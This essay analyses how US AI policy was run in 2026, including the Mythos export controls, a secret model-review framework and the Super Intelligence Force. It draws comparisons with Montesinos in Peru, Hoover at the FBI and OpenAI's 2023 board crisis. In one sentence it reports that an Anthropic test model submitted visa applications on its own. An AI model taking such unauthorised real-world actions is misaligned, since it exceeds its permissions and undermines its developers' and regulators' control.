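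Critics think the centre loses its independence under the new arrangement, and they fear that the White House could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. The Associated Press contrasts AI testing with car safety, where a federal agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards. People outside the government cannot look up test results for a new AI model in the same way.

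Others argue that working closer to Trump could give the centre more prominence, and perhaps more money. A tiny office without a permanent head is unlikely to get a cabinet secretary's attention, and a warning that reaches the White House quickly may do more good than a report on a website. OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

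The centre's independence was never very secure, because its staff work under a commerce secretary whom the president can dismiss. Trump could always have demanded their results through the normal chain of command, but an informal route bypasses the people in that chain, who might have objected to a change or kept a record of it. There is no evidence that anyone at the White House has altered a finding, though outsiders would struggle to detect a change now that the reports have stopped. The case for greater prominence would be stronger if the money arrived and the reports resumed, neither of which had happened by early November.

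### Who coordinated AI policy in 2026

In December 2026, The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* called Susie Wiles the "undisputed AI wrangler" of the previous eight months. Wiles, who had by then left her job as White House chief of staff, had coordinated the departments and agencies working on AI. The eight months began around April, when Anthropic announced Mythos.

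Reporting from the time gives Wiles a smaller role. In June, Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* said that she had not typically been involved in day-to-day AI policy, and listed her after two cabinet secretaries. The two accounts could both be true if she mainly coordinated between departments, or if her role grew over the summer, when senior officials met almost daily to plan possible guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). Accounts given just after someone has left can also easily overstate that person's importance.

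The table sets out what Axios and The Information reported about the main officials.

| Official | Office | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|---|
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Coordinated the departments. Listened to Bessent's worry that Mythos could affect the financial sector, and helped to reopen communication with Anthropic |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury secretary | Did not directly oversee AI testing, but was the contact when Amazon raised safety concerns about Anthropic |
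| Howard Lutnick | Commerce secretary | Signed the letter that put export controls on Anthropic |
| Sean Cairncross | National cyber director | Held technical meetings in Washington, and thought the Treasury had become too involved |
| Ryan Baasch | Deputy director, National Economic Council | Carried on Sacks's work inside the White House, including the effort to override state AI laws |

Bessent's influence extended furthest beyond his office. An unnamed source told Axios that companies and operators of critical infrastructure trusted him as a "sober actor". He then gained some formal authority. The May draft of the executive order put the Treasury in charge of a clearinghouse to coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. Frazier and Rozenshtein found it unclear why the Treasury should run it when the government has a cybersecurity agency, and suggested that Bessent's "outsized" role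 in AI policy might explain the choice. The signed order, as published in the Federal Register, kept the clearinghouse.

Cairncross had the stronger formal claim, because Congress created his office to coordinate national cyber policy and the Senate confirms its head. But Bessent and his White House allies thought Cairncross had not responded to the new models with enough urgency, and the dispute worsened in June. A White House spokeswoman said the two men were working closely together. Cairncross has since left, and Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, is acting in his place, according to GovCIO Media's *Who’s in Charge of AI and SI at Top Federal Agencies*. No public evidence connects his departure to the dispute, and most of what is known about it comes from anonymous sources.

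### How the government took Mythos 5 off the market

In June 2026 Lutnick sent the letter imposing export controls on Anthropic, and the company's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models went offline. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government then worked with Anthropic to strengthen the models' security before they became available again. Of all the government's actions on AI that year, this came closest to outright control, because officials made a release decision that a company normally makes.

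The legal basis was export control law, though neither Axios nor Forlini names the regulation. It was probably issued under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad. The department can impose this requirement on a single company by letter. Its rules can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. That may be why an export restriction removed a model from the American market, since a company with very many online customers cannot easily tell which of them are foreign. The Act exempts most of these decisions from the usual public comment requirements and the usual route to court review.

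Earlier the same month Trump had signed an order with a clause against mandatory licensing, but the clause applied only to what its own section authorised and did not limit the government's powers under other laws. Axios judged that the export controls had in effect created a licensing regime that could eventually reach other developers. Sacks had feared that voluntary review would become compulsory approval. Something like compulsory approval did arrive within weeks, but through export controls rather than the order he had fought. Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that a White House without an orderly process would improvise under pressure and overreach, and their warning now looks more accurate than his.

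Lutnick exercised the formal power by signing the letter, but it is less clear who made the decision. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to its models, had taken its safety concerns to Bessent, but Axios does not say that this led to the letter. Lutnick had reportedly been out of favour not long before, and he may have been carrying out a decision made by others in the White House. An unnamed senior official praised him afterwards for "fixing a problem".

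A signed letter is a better record than a phone call because it has a date and a responsible official, and Congress can demand a copy. But the public accounts do not show what evidence the government had, or what standard Anthropic had to meet to get its models back. Another developer could learn from the episode that the government was able to stop a release, but not how to avoid the same treatment.

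### The framework that only companies have seen

The June order gave the government 60 days, until 1 August, to design the voluntary procedure for reviewing new models. On 4 August several companies, including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, went to Washington to discuss the current draft. Forlini reported that day that the White House had no plans to publish it, and that only selected companies that might take part would know the details. It was not clear whether the text was final.

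Several government bodies share responsibility for the design. heise's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* lists the NSA, the Treasury and the federal cybersecurity agency, and Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) adds the White House science office. No official has publicly taken responsibility for keeping the framework secret, and the White House has not given a reason. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules to regulate the most important tech in the world".

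There is a reasonable case for keeping the benchmark classified, as the order requires, because publishing its hacking tests could help attackers or let developers train their models to pass. But this doesn't justify hiding the procedure. The government could say how long a review lasts, who chooses the "trusted partners" that get a model early, and what a company can do if it disagrees, without revealing the test questions.

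The framework was easier to keep secret because it was voluntary. A federal agency normally has to publish a proposal and take comments before it issues a rule that binds the public, but it can generally skip this step for a framework that binds nobody. Sacks and parts of the industry had wanted the system to stay voluntary. One consequence was that the companies under review could comment on the draft while independent researchers could not.

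Reviews were happening anyway. The government had worked closely with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said it had given officials early access to a model released later that month. The order is public, but the framework is not, and the testing centre had stopped publishing results by August. Anyone outside the government and the companies would have had trouble finding out what the reviewers were looking for or had found.

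### The Super Intelligence Force

On Sunday 4 October Trump announced on social media that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, would lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The group would report to Trump and Wiles, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Bessent as members too.

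The group has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and to determine what the federal government should be responsible for, according to the Wall Street Journal account in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Clayton also told the Journal that the group would prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026). The 120 days began on 15 October, when the group adopted its charter, so the report is due by 12 February 2027.

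Clayton has to reconcile two camps. Curi reported that Bessent and Wiles had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Michael worried that regulation would slow development or reduce competition. Sacks is not one of the group's leaders, but he co-chairs PCAST, the advisory council from which the group commissioned a report on AI risk at its first meeting (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The report will cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability", so the technology executives on the council will help define the problem the government is trying to solve.

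The group can coordinate, consult and recommend, but the announcements mention no power to license a model, fine a company or block a release. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group did not discuss any new laws or rules at its first meeting. Michael is to build a system for developers to warn the government about breaches, hacks and similar problems. Clayton and Cairncross were to run a working group on the voluntary safety accord that AI executives had signed in September and that Trump calls "morally binding".

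The group has still issued threats. After an Anthropic test model submitted visa applications, the group's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or "a failure to take responsibility". Members could punish a company only through their other jobs. The FTC can sue a company that deceives consumers, and the Pentagon can choose its suppliers. Lutnick, whose department had forced the issue in June, is not among the four leaders.

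Gold (2026) wrote in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that the group is concentrating on existing law. Kupor and other officials think that, because of securities law, outside audits and direct reports to company boards could work almost as well as government oversight. If a company's board has been told about a serious danger, the company takes a legal risk by misleading investors about it. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, so he knows this area well. But securities law protects investors, and a model can endanger other people without threatening the share price.

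### Who confirms or oversees the AI role

The Senate confirmed Clayton as director of national intelligence in the summer of 2026. Trump later gave him his AI role in a social media post, and nobody has reported a separate vote on it. The Senate Intelligence Committee held Clayton's confirmation hearing on 15 July, more than eleven weeks before the announcement. The task force did not yet exist, so senators could not have questioned him about it.

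Clayton is still easier to hold to account than Sacks was. He is a full-time official, and the intelligence committees of both houses can summon him and influence his budget. But they supervise him as head of the intelligence agencies, and they do much of their work in private. Other committees oversee relations with AI companies, consumer protection and financial disclosure, and none of them is responsible for the whole task force. Clayton could also decline to discuss his advice to the president. Only people in the White House have a clear right to question him about his AI role and remove him from it.

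An intelligence chief who also deals with AI companies could learn a lot about them that their rivals, the public and most of Congress do not know. There is no sign that Clayton has misused such information the way J. Edgar Hoover misused the FBI's files, and Gold found that Clayton's early reviews in Washington were mostly positive. His formal authority over AI is small. He can call meetings and send the president recommendations, and his influence beyond that depends on Trump's support.

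The arrangement that Trump announced in October had changed by December. Wiles, one of the two people the group reported to, had left, and so had Cairncross. The Information described a "void" that the White House was trying to fill. A new chief of staff can take Wiles's place in the reporting line, but her ability to make rival departments cooperate probably came more from Trump's trust than from her title. Her departure could give Clayton more freedom or deprive him of an ally who could settle disputes with the Treasury and the Pentagon.

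## Security chiefs who escaped oversight: Montesinos in Peru and Hoover at the FBI

An intelligence chief such as Clayton can learn things about the politicians who are supposed to supervise him. Two earlier security chiefs exploited such knowledge. Vladimiro Montesinos ran Peru's National Intelligence Service (SIN) through the 1990s without ever holding the title of chief, and had far more power than his post gave him. J. Edgar Hoover was the lawful head of the FBI from 1924 until he died in 1972, and although presidents could have dismissed him, none did.

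### An adviser who ran the intelligence service

Alberto Fujimori won Peru's presidency in 1990 with no political experience and no established party. Inflation was above 7,000%, and a Maoist guerrilla movement, the Shining Path, was at war with the state. Montesinos was a former army officer who had spent time in a military prison in the 1970s and then worked as a lawyer for drug traffickers. The army had lost much of its prestige in the war, and Fujimori had no allies in it, but Montesinos still had contacts there. McMillan and Zoido, in *How to Subvert Democracy* (2004), cite a Peruvian analyst who thought Montesinos rose to power by bringing together a weak president and a weak army.

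Fujimori first wanted to make Montesinos head of the SIN, Peru's intelligence service. The prime minister objected, so Fujimori made him an adviser in the director's office, according to *The Judgment Against Fujimori for Human Rights Violations*, the 2009 ruling in which Peru's Supreme Court convicted the former president of murder and kidnapping. The advisory post became formal only after a public outcry. An army general, Salazar Monroe, held the title of chief while Montesinos exercised the chief's authority. The prime minister's objection may have helped Montesinos, since someone else now had to answer for the service in public.

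The court found that by the end of 1990 senior officers could no longer approach Fujimori directly and had to go through Montesinos. He spoke for the president and the generals in their dealings with each other, so neither side could easily check what he told them. He also recommended officers for the top commands and proposed the laws that extended the SIN's reach. Decrees of November 1991 made the service answer directly to the president and required ministries to hand over any information it requested, under threat of criminal penalties. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains real authority by knowing more than his boss, and Montesinos also controlled who else could inform Fujimori.

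Congress did not supervise the SIN's budget, which was secret and grew more than fiftyfold between 1990 and 2000. By the end, Montesinos could spend about $1.1 million of it a month without accounting for it, and he got about $750,000 more in unrecorded cash from the armed forces and the interior ministry. His bookkeeper put the service's total income in 2000 at $8 million to $9 million a month. By then his appointees held all 17 top military posts. Thirteen had been his classmates at the military academy, and one was his brother-in-law. He blackmailed others, reportedly including military officers, with films from a brothel where his agents had hidden cameras.

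Accounts differ on how far Montesinos controlled Fujimori. Montesinos boasted that the president was "completely malleable", while Fujimori said after he fell from power that he had not known what his adviser was doing. Both claims were self-serving. The Supreme Court held that Montesinos was Fujimori's direct subordinate and answered to him alone, but McMillan and Zoido argue that Fujimori could not dismiss Montesinos, who had enough on tape to destroy him.

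The two views are compatible if the relationship changed over time. The court was mainly concerned with killings by an army death squad in 1991 and 1992, when Fujimori was using Montesinos to bring the army and the intelligence agencies under his control. McMillan and Zoido's evidence comes from 1998 to 2000. An adviser who began as the president's instrument could have gathered enough material over those years to make removing him very dangerous for the president.

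### What Montesinos paid for judges, legislators and television

Montesinos bribed many of the people who could have checked him, demanded signed receipts and filmed the handovers in his office. No court would enforce a contract for a bribe, so he used these records to hold people to their side of the bargain. A tape proved the other person's guilt, but releasing it would also incriminate Montesinos, so it was a threat of last resort. He usually paid in monthly instalments, so anyone who broke with him lost future income. One congressman who changed parties signed a "commitment of honour" promising to take instructions directly from the bearer of the document.

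McMillan and Zoido used the receipts, tapes, court evidence and testimony to draw up a price list in US dollars.

| Recipients | Typical monthly bribe | Estimated total per month |
|---|---|---|
| Senior judges | $5,000 to $10,000, two or three times their salary | About $250,000 for all judges, partly a guess |
| Legislators | $5,000 to $20,000 | Less than $300,000 |
| Owners of the three main private television channels | $500,000 to $1.5 million | More than $3 million for all channels |

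The owners of Channel 2 signed a contract that gave Montesinos full control of the news for $500,000 a month. The contract identified him only as "the Contractor", and he kept the sole copy. He could review each day's bulletins before broadcast, and the channel could not show anything about politics without his written approval. If he paid late, he owed a penalty of 1% a day, rising to 5% after a week.

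McMillan and Zoido infer from these prices that television was the strongest check on the government. They use revealed preference, which measures how much someone values a thing by what he gives up to get it. They offer two explanations for why television cost so much more.

One reason television owners could demand more than judges or legislators was their bargaining power. Fujimori's party won 51 of the 120 seats in Congress in 2000 and needed ten more for a majority. Montesinos paid 12 opposition members to change sides and five more to stay in the opposition as informants. He could ignore the other 52. On the Supreme Court, he needed three of the five judges. Because there were more corruptible judges and legislators than he needed, none of them could ask for much. But a single popular television channel could expose him no matter how many others he had bought, so each owner could demand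 a large share of what the whole arrangement was worth to Montesinos.

The other explanation concerns what broadcasting does. Citizens can bring down a government if enough of them act together, but each will stay at home unless he expects others to come out. It is not enough for many people to know about a crime privately. They must also know that everyone else knows, and a television broadcast achieves this. McMillan and Zoido write the value of control to Montesinos as V(M, J), where M is 1 if he controls the media and 0 if he does not, and J does the same for the judiciary. Their claim is that

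V(1, 1) > V(1, 0) > 0, and V(0, 1) = 0

Controlling the courts was useful to Montesinos only if he also controlled the media, because a free broadcaster could still turn the public against him. Controlling the media was useful even without the courts, though more useful with them.

### How much the prices prove

The size of a bribe depends on the seller's position as well as the buyer's fear. Television owners were richer than judges, so a few thousand dollars would not have tempted them. McMillan and Zoido doubt that this explains everything, since the channels were deep in debt and their owners needed the money. But by their own bargaining argument, an individual judge was cheap because other judges were for sale, so his price tells us little about how strong the courts were as a whole. If every important act had required one particular judge's consent, he would probably have been expensive.

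The data on judges are also incomplete, it is unclear how often judges were paid, and some of the evidence comes from people with reasons to lie. All the evidence dates from 1998 to 2000, when Montesinos was trying to get Fujimori a third term and television mattered more than usual. The price table also leaves out control he gained without cash, such as his control of the army through promotions. This omission matters because a hostile army could have removed him faster than any broadcaster could.

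Baruch Ivcher, the majority owner of Channel 2, said he had turned down a $19 million bribe. In 1997, after his channel reported on torture inside the SIN and on Montesinos's income, the government took away his Peruvian citizenship. Because foreigners could not own television channels, a compliant judge was able to give control to minority shareholders, who then took Montesinos's money. The case supports McMillan and Zoido's point that the checks depend on one another, since a judge, who cost less to bribe than a broadcaster, helped to silence Ivcher. But it also makes it less clear that one check ranks above the others. Silencing Ivcher led to protests in Lima and a critical resolution in the US House of Representatives.

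The prices Montesinos paid show only which checks he thought were dangerous, and he misjudged one, a small cable channel called Channel N, which he did not bribe. Its owners also published *El Comercio*, a financially sound newspaper that valued its reputation, so he may have been unable to buy the channel. He may also have thought the channel did not matter, because it had only tens of thousands of subscribers. He dismissed *El Comercio* because it printed 80,000 copies, while Channel 4 reached two million people.

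### The video that ended his power

Montesinos's bookkeeper, Matilde Pinchi Pinchi, took a tape from his office that showed him paying an opposition congressman, Alberto Kouri, $15,000 to join Fujimori's side. Two other opposition congressmen obtained it and played it at a press conference in a Lima hotel on 14 September 2000. Montesinos told the television owners to play the story down and warned them, "If I am screwed, then so are all of you." Channel N showed the tape repeatedly, and activists put up large screens in the streets for people who did not subscribe to the channel. The other channels then broadcast it too, perhaps because too many people had seen it for them to ignore it.

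Two days after the press conference, Fujimori announced that he was dismissing Montesinos and calling a new election (Chauvin, 2002, *Montesinos receives 9-year sentence*). Fujimori fled to Japan and resigned by fax in November. Montesinos went into hiding, and the Venezuelan authorities arrested him the following June. Fujimori had had the legal power to dismiss Montesinos all along, but using it made no sense while both men depended on the tapes staying secret. Once one of the tapes was public, keeping Montesinos no longer protected Fujimori.

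Exposure does not always bring down a leader. In the same year, an opposition politician in Ukraine released recordings in which President Leonid Kuchma seemed to order officials to harass his opponents and manipulate a vote. Thousands protested, but Kuchma stayed in office. McMillan and Zoido suggest that Peru was different because its economy had slowed, Fujimori had just won a blatantly rigged election, and viewers could see the money change hands. The broadcast may therefore have been only the final blow to a government already in trouble.

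In July 2002 a court sentenced Montesinos to just over nine years in prison for illegally running the SIN, which he admitted he had led without an appointment. The judge also ordered him to pay about $2.8 million in damages (Human Rights Watch, 2002). Prosecutors called the charge a minor one, and it was the first of more than 70 (Mauro, 2002). But the conviction punished informal power itself, since the offence was exercising the authority of an office he did not hold.

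In November 2026 the courts refused to release Montesinos, then 81, and he is due to stay in prison until 2037, according to La Prensa Austral's *Confirman que Vladimiro Montesinos, exasesor de Alberto Fujimori, continuará en prisión* (2026). A request for house arrest in a separate case about letter bombs was still pending later that month, according to Chávez Cardoza's *Vladimiro Montesinos* (2026). These judges could not have held him to account while he was choosing which of their colleagues heard sensitive cases.

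### Hoover's 48 years in a lawful post

Hoover could hold his role openly, as director of the FBI. His superior was the attorney general, and he had no fixed term, so any president could have dismissed him at any time, but eight presidents kept him in office for a total of almost 48 years.

In 1936, the White House and the Justice Department, not Congress, set up the domestic intelligence structure of Hoover's FBI. Congress made no substantial inquiry into it for the next 40 years, according to the Church Committee's *Supplementary Detailed Staff Reports on Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976). The committee, a Senate body under Frank Church, began its investigation in 1975, three years after Hoover's death.

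The Church Committee's *Intelligence Activities and the Rights of Americans* (1976) reported that FBI headquarters held more than 480,000 files on "subversion" and 33,000 on "extremism", and that the bureau carried out 740,000 investigations of "subversive matters" between 1955 and 1975. These figures include three years after Hoover's death. The targets ranged from the women's liberation movement to conservative Christian groups and opponents of the Vietnam War. Few of those files can have given Hoover any hold over a president. The more useful material was in a much smaller collection marked "Official and Confidential", which he kept in his own office, apart from the main records. It included damaging information about prominent people.

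The attorneys general who were supposed to supervise Hoover depended on the FBI to tell them what it was doing. Francis Biddle, who held the post during the Second World War, later warned that the bureau enjoyed "virtual freedom from control". Presidents also had reason not to look closely, because Hoover supplied them with political intelligence. The Church Committee found that every administration from Franklin Roosevelt's to Richard Nixon's had accepted such material. Lyndon Johnson had an FBI team report to him on civil rights activists at the 1964 Democratic convention. A president who had used the FBI like this could hardly expose Hoover without exposing himself. Montesinos's tapes gave him a hold over people for much the same reason.

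Hoover was also popular. From the 1930s he cultivated journalists and film-makers, who presented his agents as heroes, and a television drama made with the FBI's help ran for nine years from 1965. A president who dismissed him would have had to justify it to a public that admired him. In 1964 Johnson exempted him from the rule that would have made him retire at 70.

### What the FBI did with this freedom

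The Church Committee concluded that the intelligence agencies had at times broken the law and infringed citizens' constitutional rights. Officials often had not considered whether a programme was legal, and sometimes they went ahead knowing it might be illegal. The best-known programme was COINTELPRO, a set of secret operations that ran from 1956 to 1971. The committee's *COINTELPRO* (1976) calls the name, short for "counterintelligence program", a misnomer for covert action against people at home. The committee identified five groups of targets and listed national security and preventing violence among the purposes, but also protecting the existing social and political order.

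Under Hoover, FBI agents targeted activists by spreading false information, trying to get people fired and encouraging rival groups to fight. In 1964 they sent Martin Luther King Jr. a tape from hidden microphones with an anonymous letter, which he understood as an invitation to kill himself. The evidence for these actions is much stronger than most evidence of informal power, because it comes from the bureau's own memoranda and from sworn testimony. It is harder to prove how Hoover treated the politicians above him.

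### Did he use the files as threats?

William Sullivan, who ran the FBI's domestic intelligence division until 1971, said that when agents came across something embarrassing about a senator, Hoover would routinely send someone to tell the senator and promise that nobody else would hear of it. Popular biographies by Curt Gentry and Anthony Summers rely partly on such stories and treat blackmail as central to Hoover's power. However, Sullivan had a grievance against Hoover, who had forced him out of the FBI.

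The historian Athan Theoharis, who obtained many of the secret files under freedom of information law, documented how Hoover collected damaging material. Theoharis also rejected some of the more sensational claims about Hoover. Beverly Gage puts more weight on consent in her 2022 biography *G-Man*, arguing that Hoover lasted because presidents of both parties, Congress and much of the public supported what he did.

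One episode shows why the dispute is hard to settle. In early 1962 the FBI learned that a woman who was in telephone contact with President John F. Kennedy also knew a Chicago mafia boss, Sam Giancana. Hoover had lunch with Kennedy on 22 March. The Church Committee found from telephone logs that the last recorded call between the woman and the White House took place a few hours later. No record of the lunch conversation survives. Hoover may have threatened Kennedy or given him a warning that any FBI director would have had a duty to give, but in either case Kennedy learned what Hoover knew.

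Some evidence may also have disappeared. Hoover's secretary, Helen Gandy, destroyed many of the papers from his office after he died, and later testified that they were only personal.

There is better evidence that Hoover was feared than that he explicitly blackmailed anyone. In October 1971 Nixon, who wanted Hoover to retire, told aides in a taped conversation that Hoover might bring down the temple with him, including Nixon, but he did not say that Hoover had threatened him. Fear cannot explain Hoover's whole career, because he had already been director for 12 years when the FBI took on its broader intelligence role in 1936. Support from his superiors probably kept him in the post for the first decades, and fear probably became more important towards the end.

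Hoover's independence was occasionally useful. In 1970 Nixon approved a plan by an aide, Tom Charles Huston, to lift limits on intelligence agencies' use of burglary, wiretaps and mail opening. Hoover objected through the attorney general, and Nixon withdrew his approval within days. Hoover acted less from principle than from fear of being caught, since his own agents had used these methods for years. But a director whom Nixon could easily have fired might not have resisted. The reversal is also some of the clearest evidence of how much authority Hoover had in practice.

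### Senate confirmation and the ten-year limit

In 1968, while Hoover was still in office, Congress passed a law that made his successors presidential appointees who needed the Senate's approval. The Senate had passed the measure twice before, but the House had not, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nomination and Confirmation of the FBI Director*. In the debates, senators cited Hoover's age, the FBI's growth under him, and the need for Congress to supervise the bureau better once he had gone.

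The limit on the FBI director's term followed in October 1976. The text, which the FBI reproduces in *The Position of FBI Director*, restricts anyone appointed after 1 June 1973 to a single ten-year term.

When Congress set a ten-year term for FBI directors, it was worried about two opposite dangers, as Lawfare's *Why Did Congress Set a Ten Year Term for the FBI Director* (2024) explains. One was another Hoover, who could stay long enough to collect secrets and favours and then answer to nobody. The other was a director who did whatever the president wanted. Nixon's acting director after Hoover, L. Patrick Gray, had given the White House daily briefings on the FBI's Watergate investigation and destroyed documents related to it. A ten-year term is longer than the two four-year terms a president can win, so in principle a director can outlast the president who chose him.

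In practice the law deals much better with the first danger. The Congressional Research Service's *FBI Director Nominations, 1973-2017* (2018) notes that the law places no conditions on the president's power to remove a director. Bill Clinton dismissed William Sessions in 1993 after an ethics inquiry. Trump dismissed James Comey in 2017, less than four years into his term, while the FBI was investigating links between Trump's campaign and Russia. Comey's successor, Christopher Wray, resigned in January 2025 with more than two years left in his term, after Trump had announced that he wanted Kash Patel in the job.

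Patel was still director in September 2026, although *Kash Patel's FBI loses another top official* (Walker, 2026) described steady turnover among the senior officials around him. Robert Mueller is the only director since Hoover to have served a full ten years. Congress can override the ten-year cap by passing a law, as it did in 2011 to let Mueller stay for two more years (Congressional Research Service, *FBI Director*, 2014).

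Congress could protect directors by allowing dismissal only for misconduct, if the courts accepted such a rule. That would make it harder for a president to stop an investigation of himself, but also harder to remove another Hoover. A term limit also does not ensure that outsiders can see the files. In the mid-1970s, after Hoover's death, Congress's audit office (GAO) complained that the attorney general had denied it proper access to the FBI's investigative files, even though the law gave it authority to examine the bureau's work.

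### What carries over to AI

Montesinos decided what Fujimori heard from the army, and attorneys general relied on Hoover for what they knew about the FBI. Apex AI, the invented company in Hadshar's profile, has a similar advantage over the council it advises. A company that hosts a government's AI advisers might also hold a record of every question officials ask them, which could reveal the kind of private worries that Hoover's agents had to tap telephones to learn. Contracts and technical safeguards can limit who sees these records, and nobody has shown that an AI company has used its records as leverage over a government. Still, anyone checking such a company would need to know who can read them.

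Peru's bribe prices are also relevant to the design of oversight. A council that decides by majority vote can fail once someone has captured just over half its members, because the honest minority may be unable to stop a decision. Several independent testers are harder to silence if each has good access to the models and can publish alone, because a developer or a government would have to silence all of them. Secrecy weakens this protection because a tester who reports only to officials can't warn the public.

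The comparison with AI is weakest on the need for human helpers. Montesinos dealt with more than 1,600 people, and Hoover needed thousands of agents and clerks. Pinchi Pinchi could take the tape because Montesinos needed someone to handle his money. In 1971 burglars exposed COINTELPRO by stealing files from a small FBI office in Pennsylvania and sending them to newspapers. They found so much because agents had to write things down for one another. If AI did this work, fewer people would have evidence to leak or a grudge against the boss. AI systems can also keep detailed logs, but these are useful as evidence only if someone outside the operation can obtain them.

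AI could have done the SIN's bookkeeping, listened to its wiretaps and monitored the evening news. But Montesinos would still have needed a majority in Congress and three Supreme Court judges, because only people who held those offices could legally cast the votes.

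## OpenAI in 2023: how staff and Microsoft reversed the board's decision

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. The directors held the legal votes and, unlike the people Montesinos bribed, used them freely. Yet four days later the company announced that Altman was coming back and that most of the directors who had dismissed him were leaving.

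### Who held which powers in November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, with a cap on investors' returns. The best public description of the arrangement is *Microsoft Corporation's partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025), a decision by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), whose staff read both companies' internal documents.

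The nonprofit owned the company that managed the subsidiary, so the nonprofit's board had the final say over strategy and management. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, were independent. Any four directors could remove the chief executive. The nonprofit had no shareholders to vote the directors out, and the directors chose their own successors.

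Microsoft was the largest investor, with $13 billion committed by January 2023, but it could vote only on the usual investor protections. Its 2019 and 2021 agreements had let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did, and the 2023 agreements dropped the right. Its practical position was much stronger, because it was OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power and had an exclusive licence to most of OpenAI's technology, apart from exceptions such as AGI. If OpenAI fell apart, Microsoft would still have the computers and the right to use much of the technology.

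### From the dismissal to the return

On Friday 17 November the three independent directors and Sutskever dismissed Altman as chief executive and director, and removed Brockman from the board. They said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them, but gave no example. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors had not consulted Microsoft, which got less than an hour's notice of the announcement. Brockman resigned that evening, and several senior researchers followed him.

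Over the weekend, investors and executives pressed the board to take Altman back. Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, later testified that he could not get clear reasons from the directors for firing Altman. Talks failed on Sunday, and the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Shortly before midnight in California, Nadella announced that Microsoft had hired Altman to lead a new AI research subsidiary.

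On Monday the staff published a letter to the board. More than 700 of about 770 employees eventually signed it, including Sutskever, who said he regretted his part in the dismissal. They wrote that they might resign and join the new Microsoft subsidiary unless the directors reinstated Altman and then stepped down. On Tuesday morning Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, publicly promised any of them a job with matching pay.

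OpenAI announced the settlement that evening. Altman would return as chief executive but not to the board. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board. D'Angelo would stay, joined by Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former Treasury secretary. The changes took effect on 29 November.

### Why a threat to leave could beat a legal right

The board had the right to decide who ran OpenAI, but it could not make anyone work there. Researchers who can build frontier models are hard to replace. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, quotes a technologist's guess that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. The guess is rough and the number has since grown, but a board about to lose nine in ten employees could not have hired replacements in time.

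A threat to leave also has to be believable, and Microsoft's offer made it much more so. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an engineer values her job at 100 if OpenAI stays intact and at 20 if most of her colleagues go. If she puts the chance of a mass departure at p, staying is worth

100(1 − p) + 20p = 100 − 80p

If her best alternative is worth 50, she leaves only when p is above 62.5%, but if Microsoft raises that value to 80, she leaves when p is above 25%. The letter also raised p, because every employee could see how many others had signed. Public knowledge of other people's intentions had a similar effect in Lima after the bribery video was shown on television.

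The staff also had a financial reason to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital had been about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion. His dismissal put the deal in doubt, and it went ahead after he returned. Nobody knows how many people signed the letter for the money, out of loyalty or because their colleagues were signing. The sale is also a reason to doubt that everyone was ready to leave, because staff who moved to Microsoft would have risked losing the chance to sell their shares. Signing carried little risk, and the signatories said only that they "may choose to resign", but the directors had to decide without knowing how many were bluffing.

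OpenAI's board had a charitable mission, whereas a board that cared only about profit would have given in quickly. According to the staff letter, board members had told executives that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with that mission. But the staff would have kept building AI at Microsoft, with no nonprofit above them, so refusing to give in could easily have led to a worse outcome by the directors' own standards. This is probably why the threat to leave worked on directors who had no shares to lose.

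Better information would not have saved OpenAI's directors on the Monday, although better explanations on the Friday might have.

### Two accounts of why the board acted

Toner and McCauley gave their reasons in *The Economist* in May 2024. They wrote that senior leaders had privately told the board of a "toxic culture of lying" under Altman, and that his conduct had undermined the board's ability to oversee the company. In a podcast interview the same month, Toner said the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

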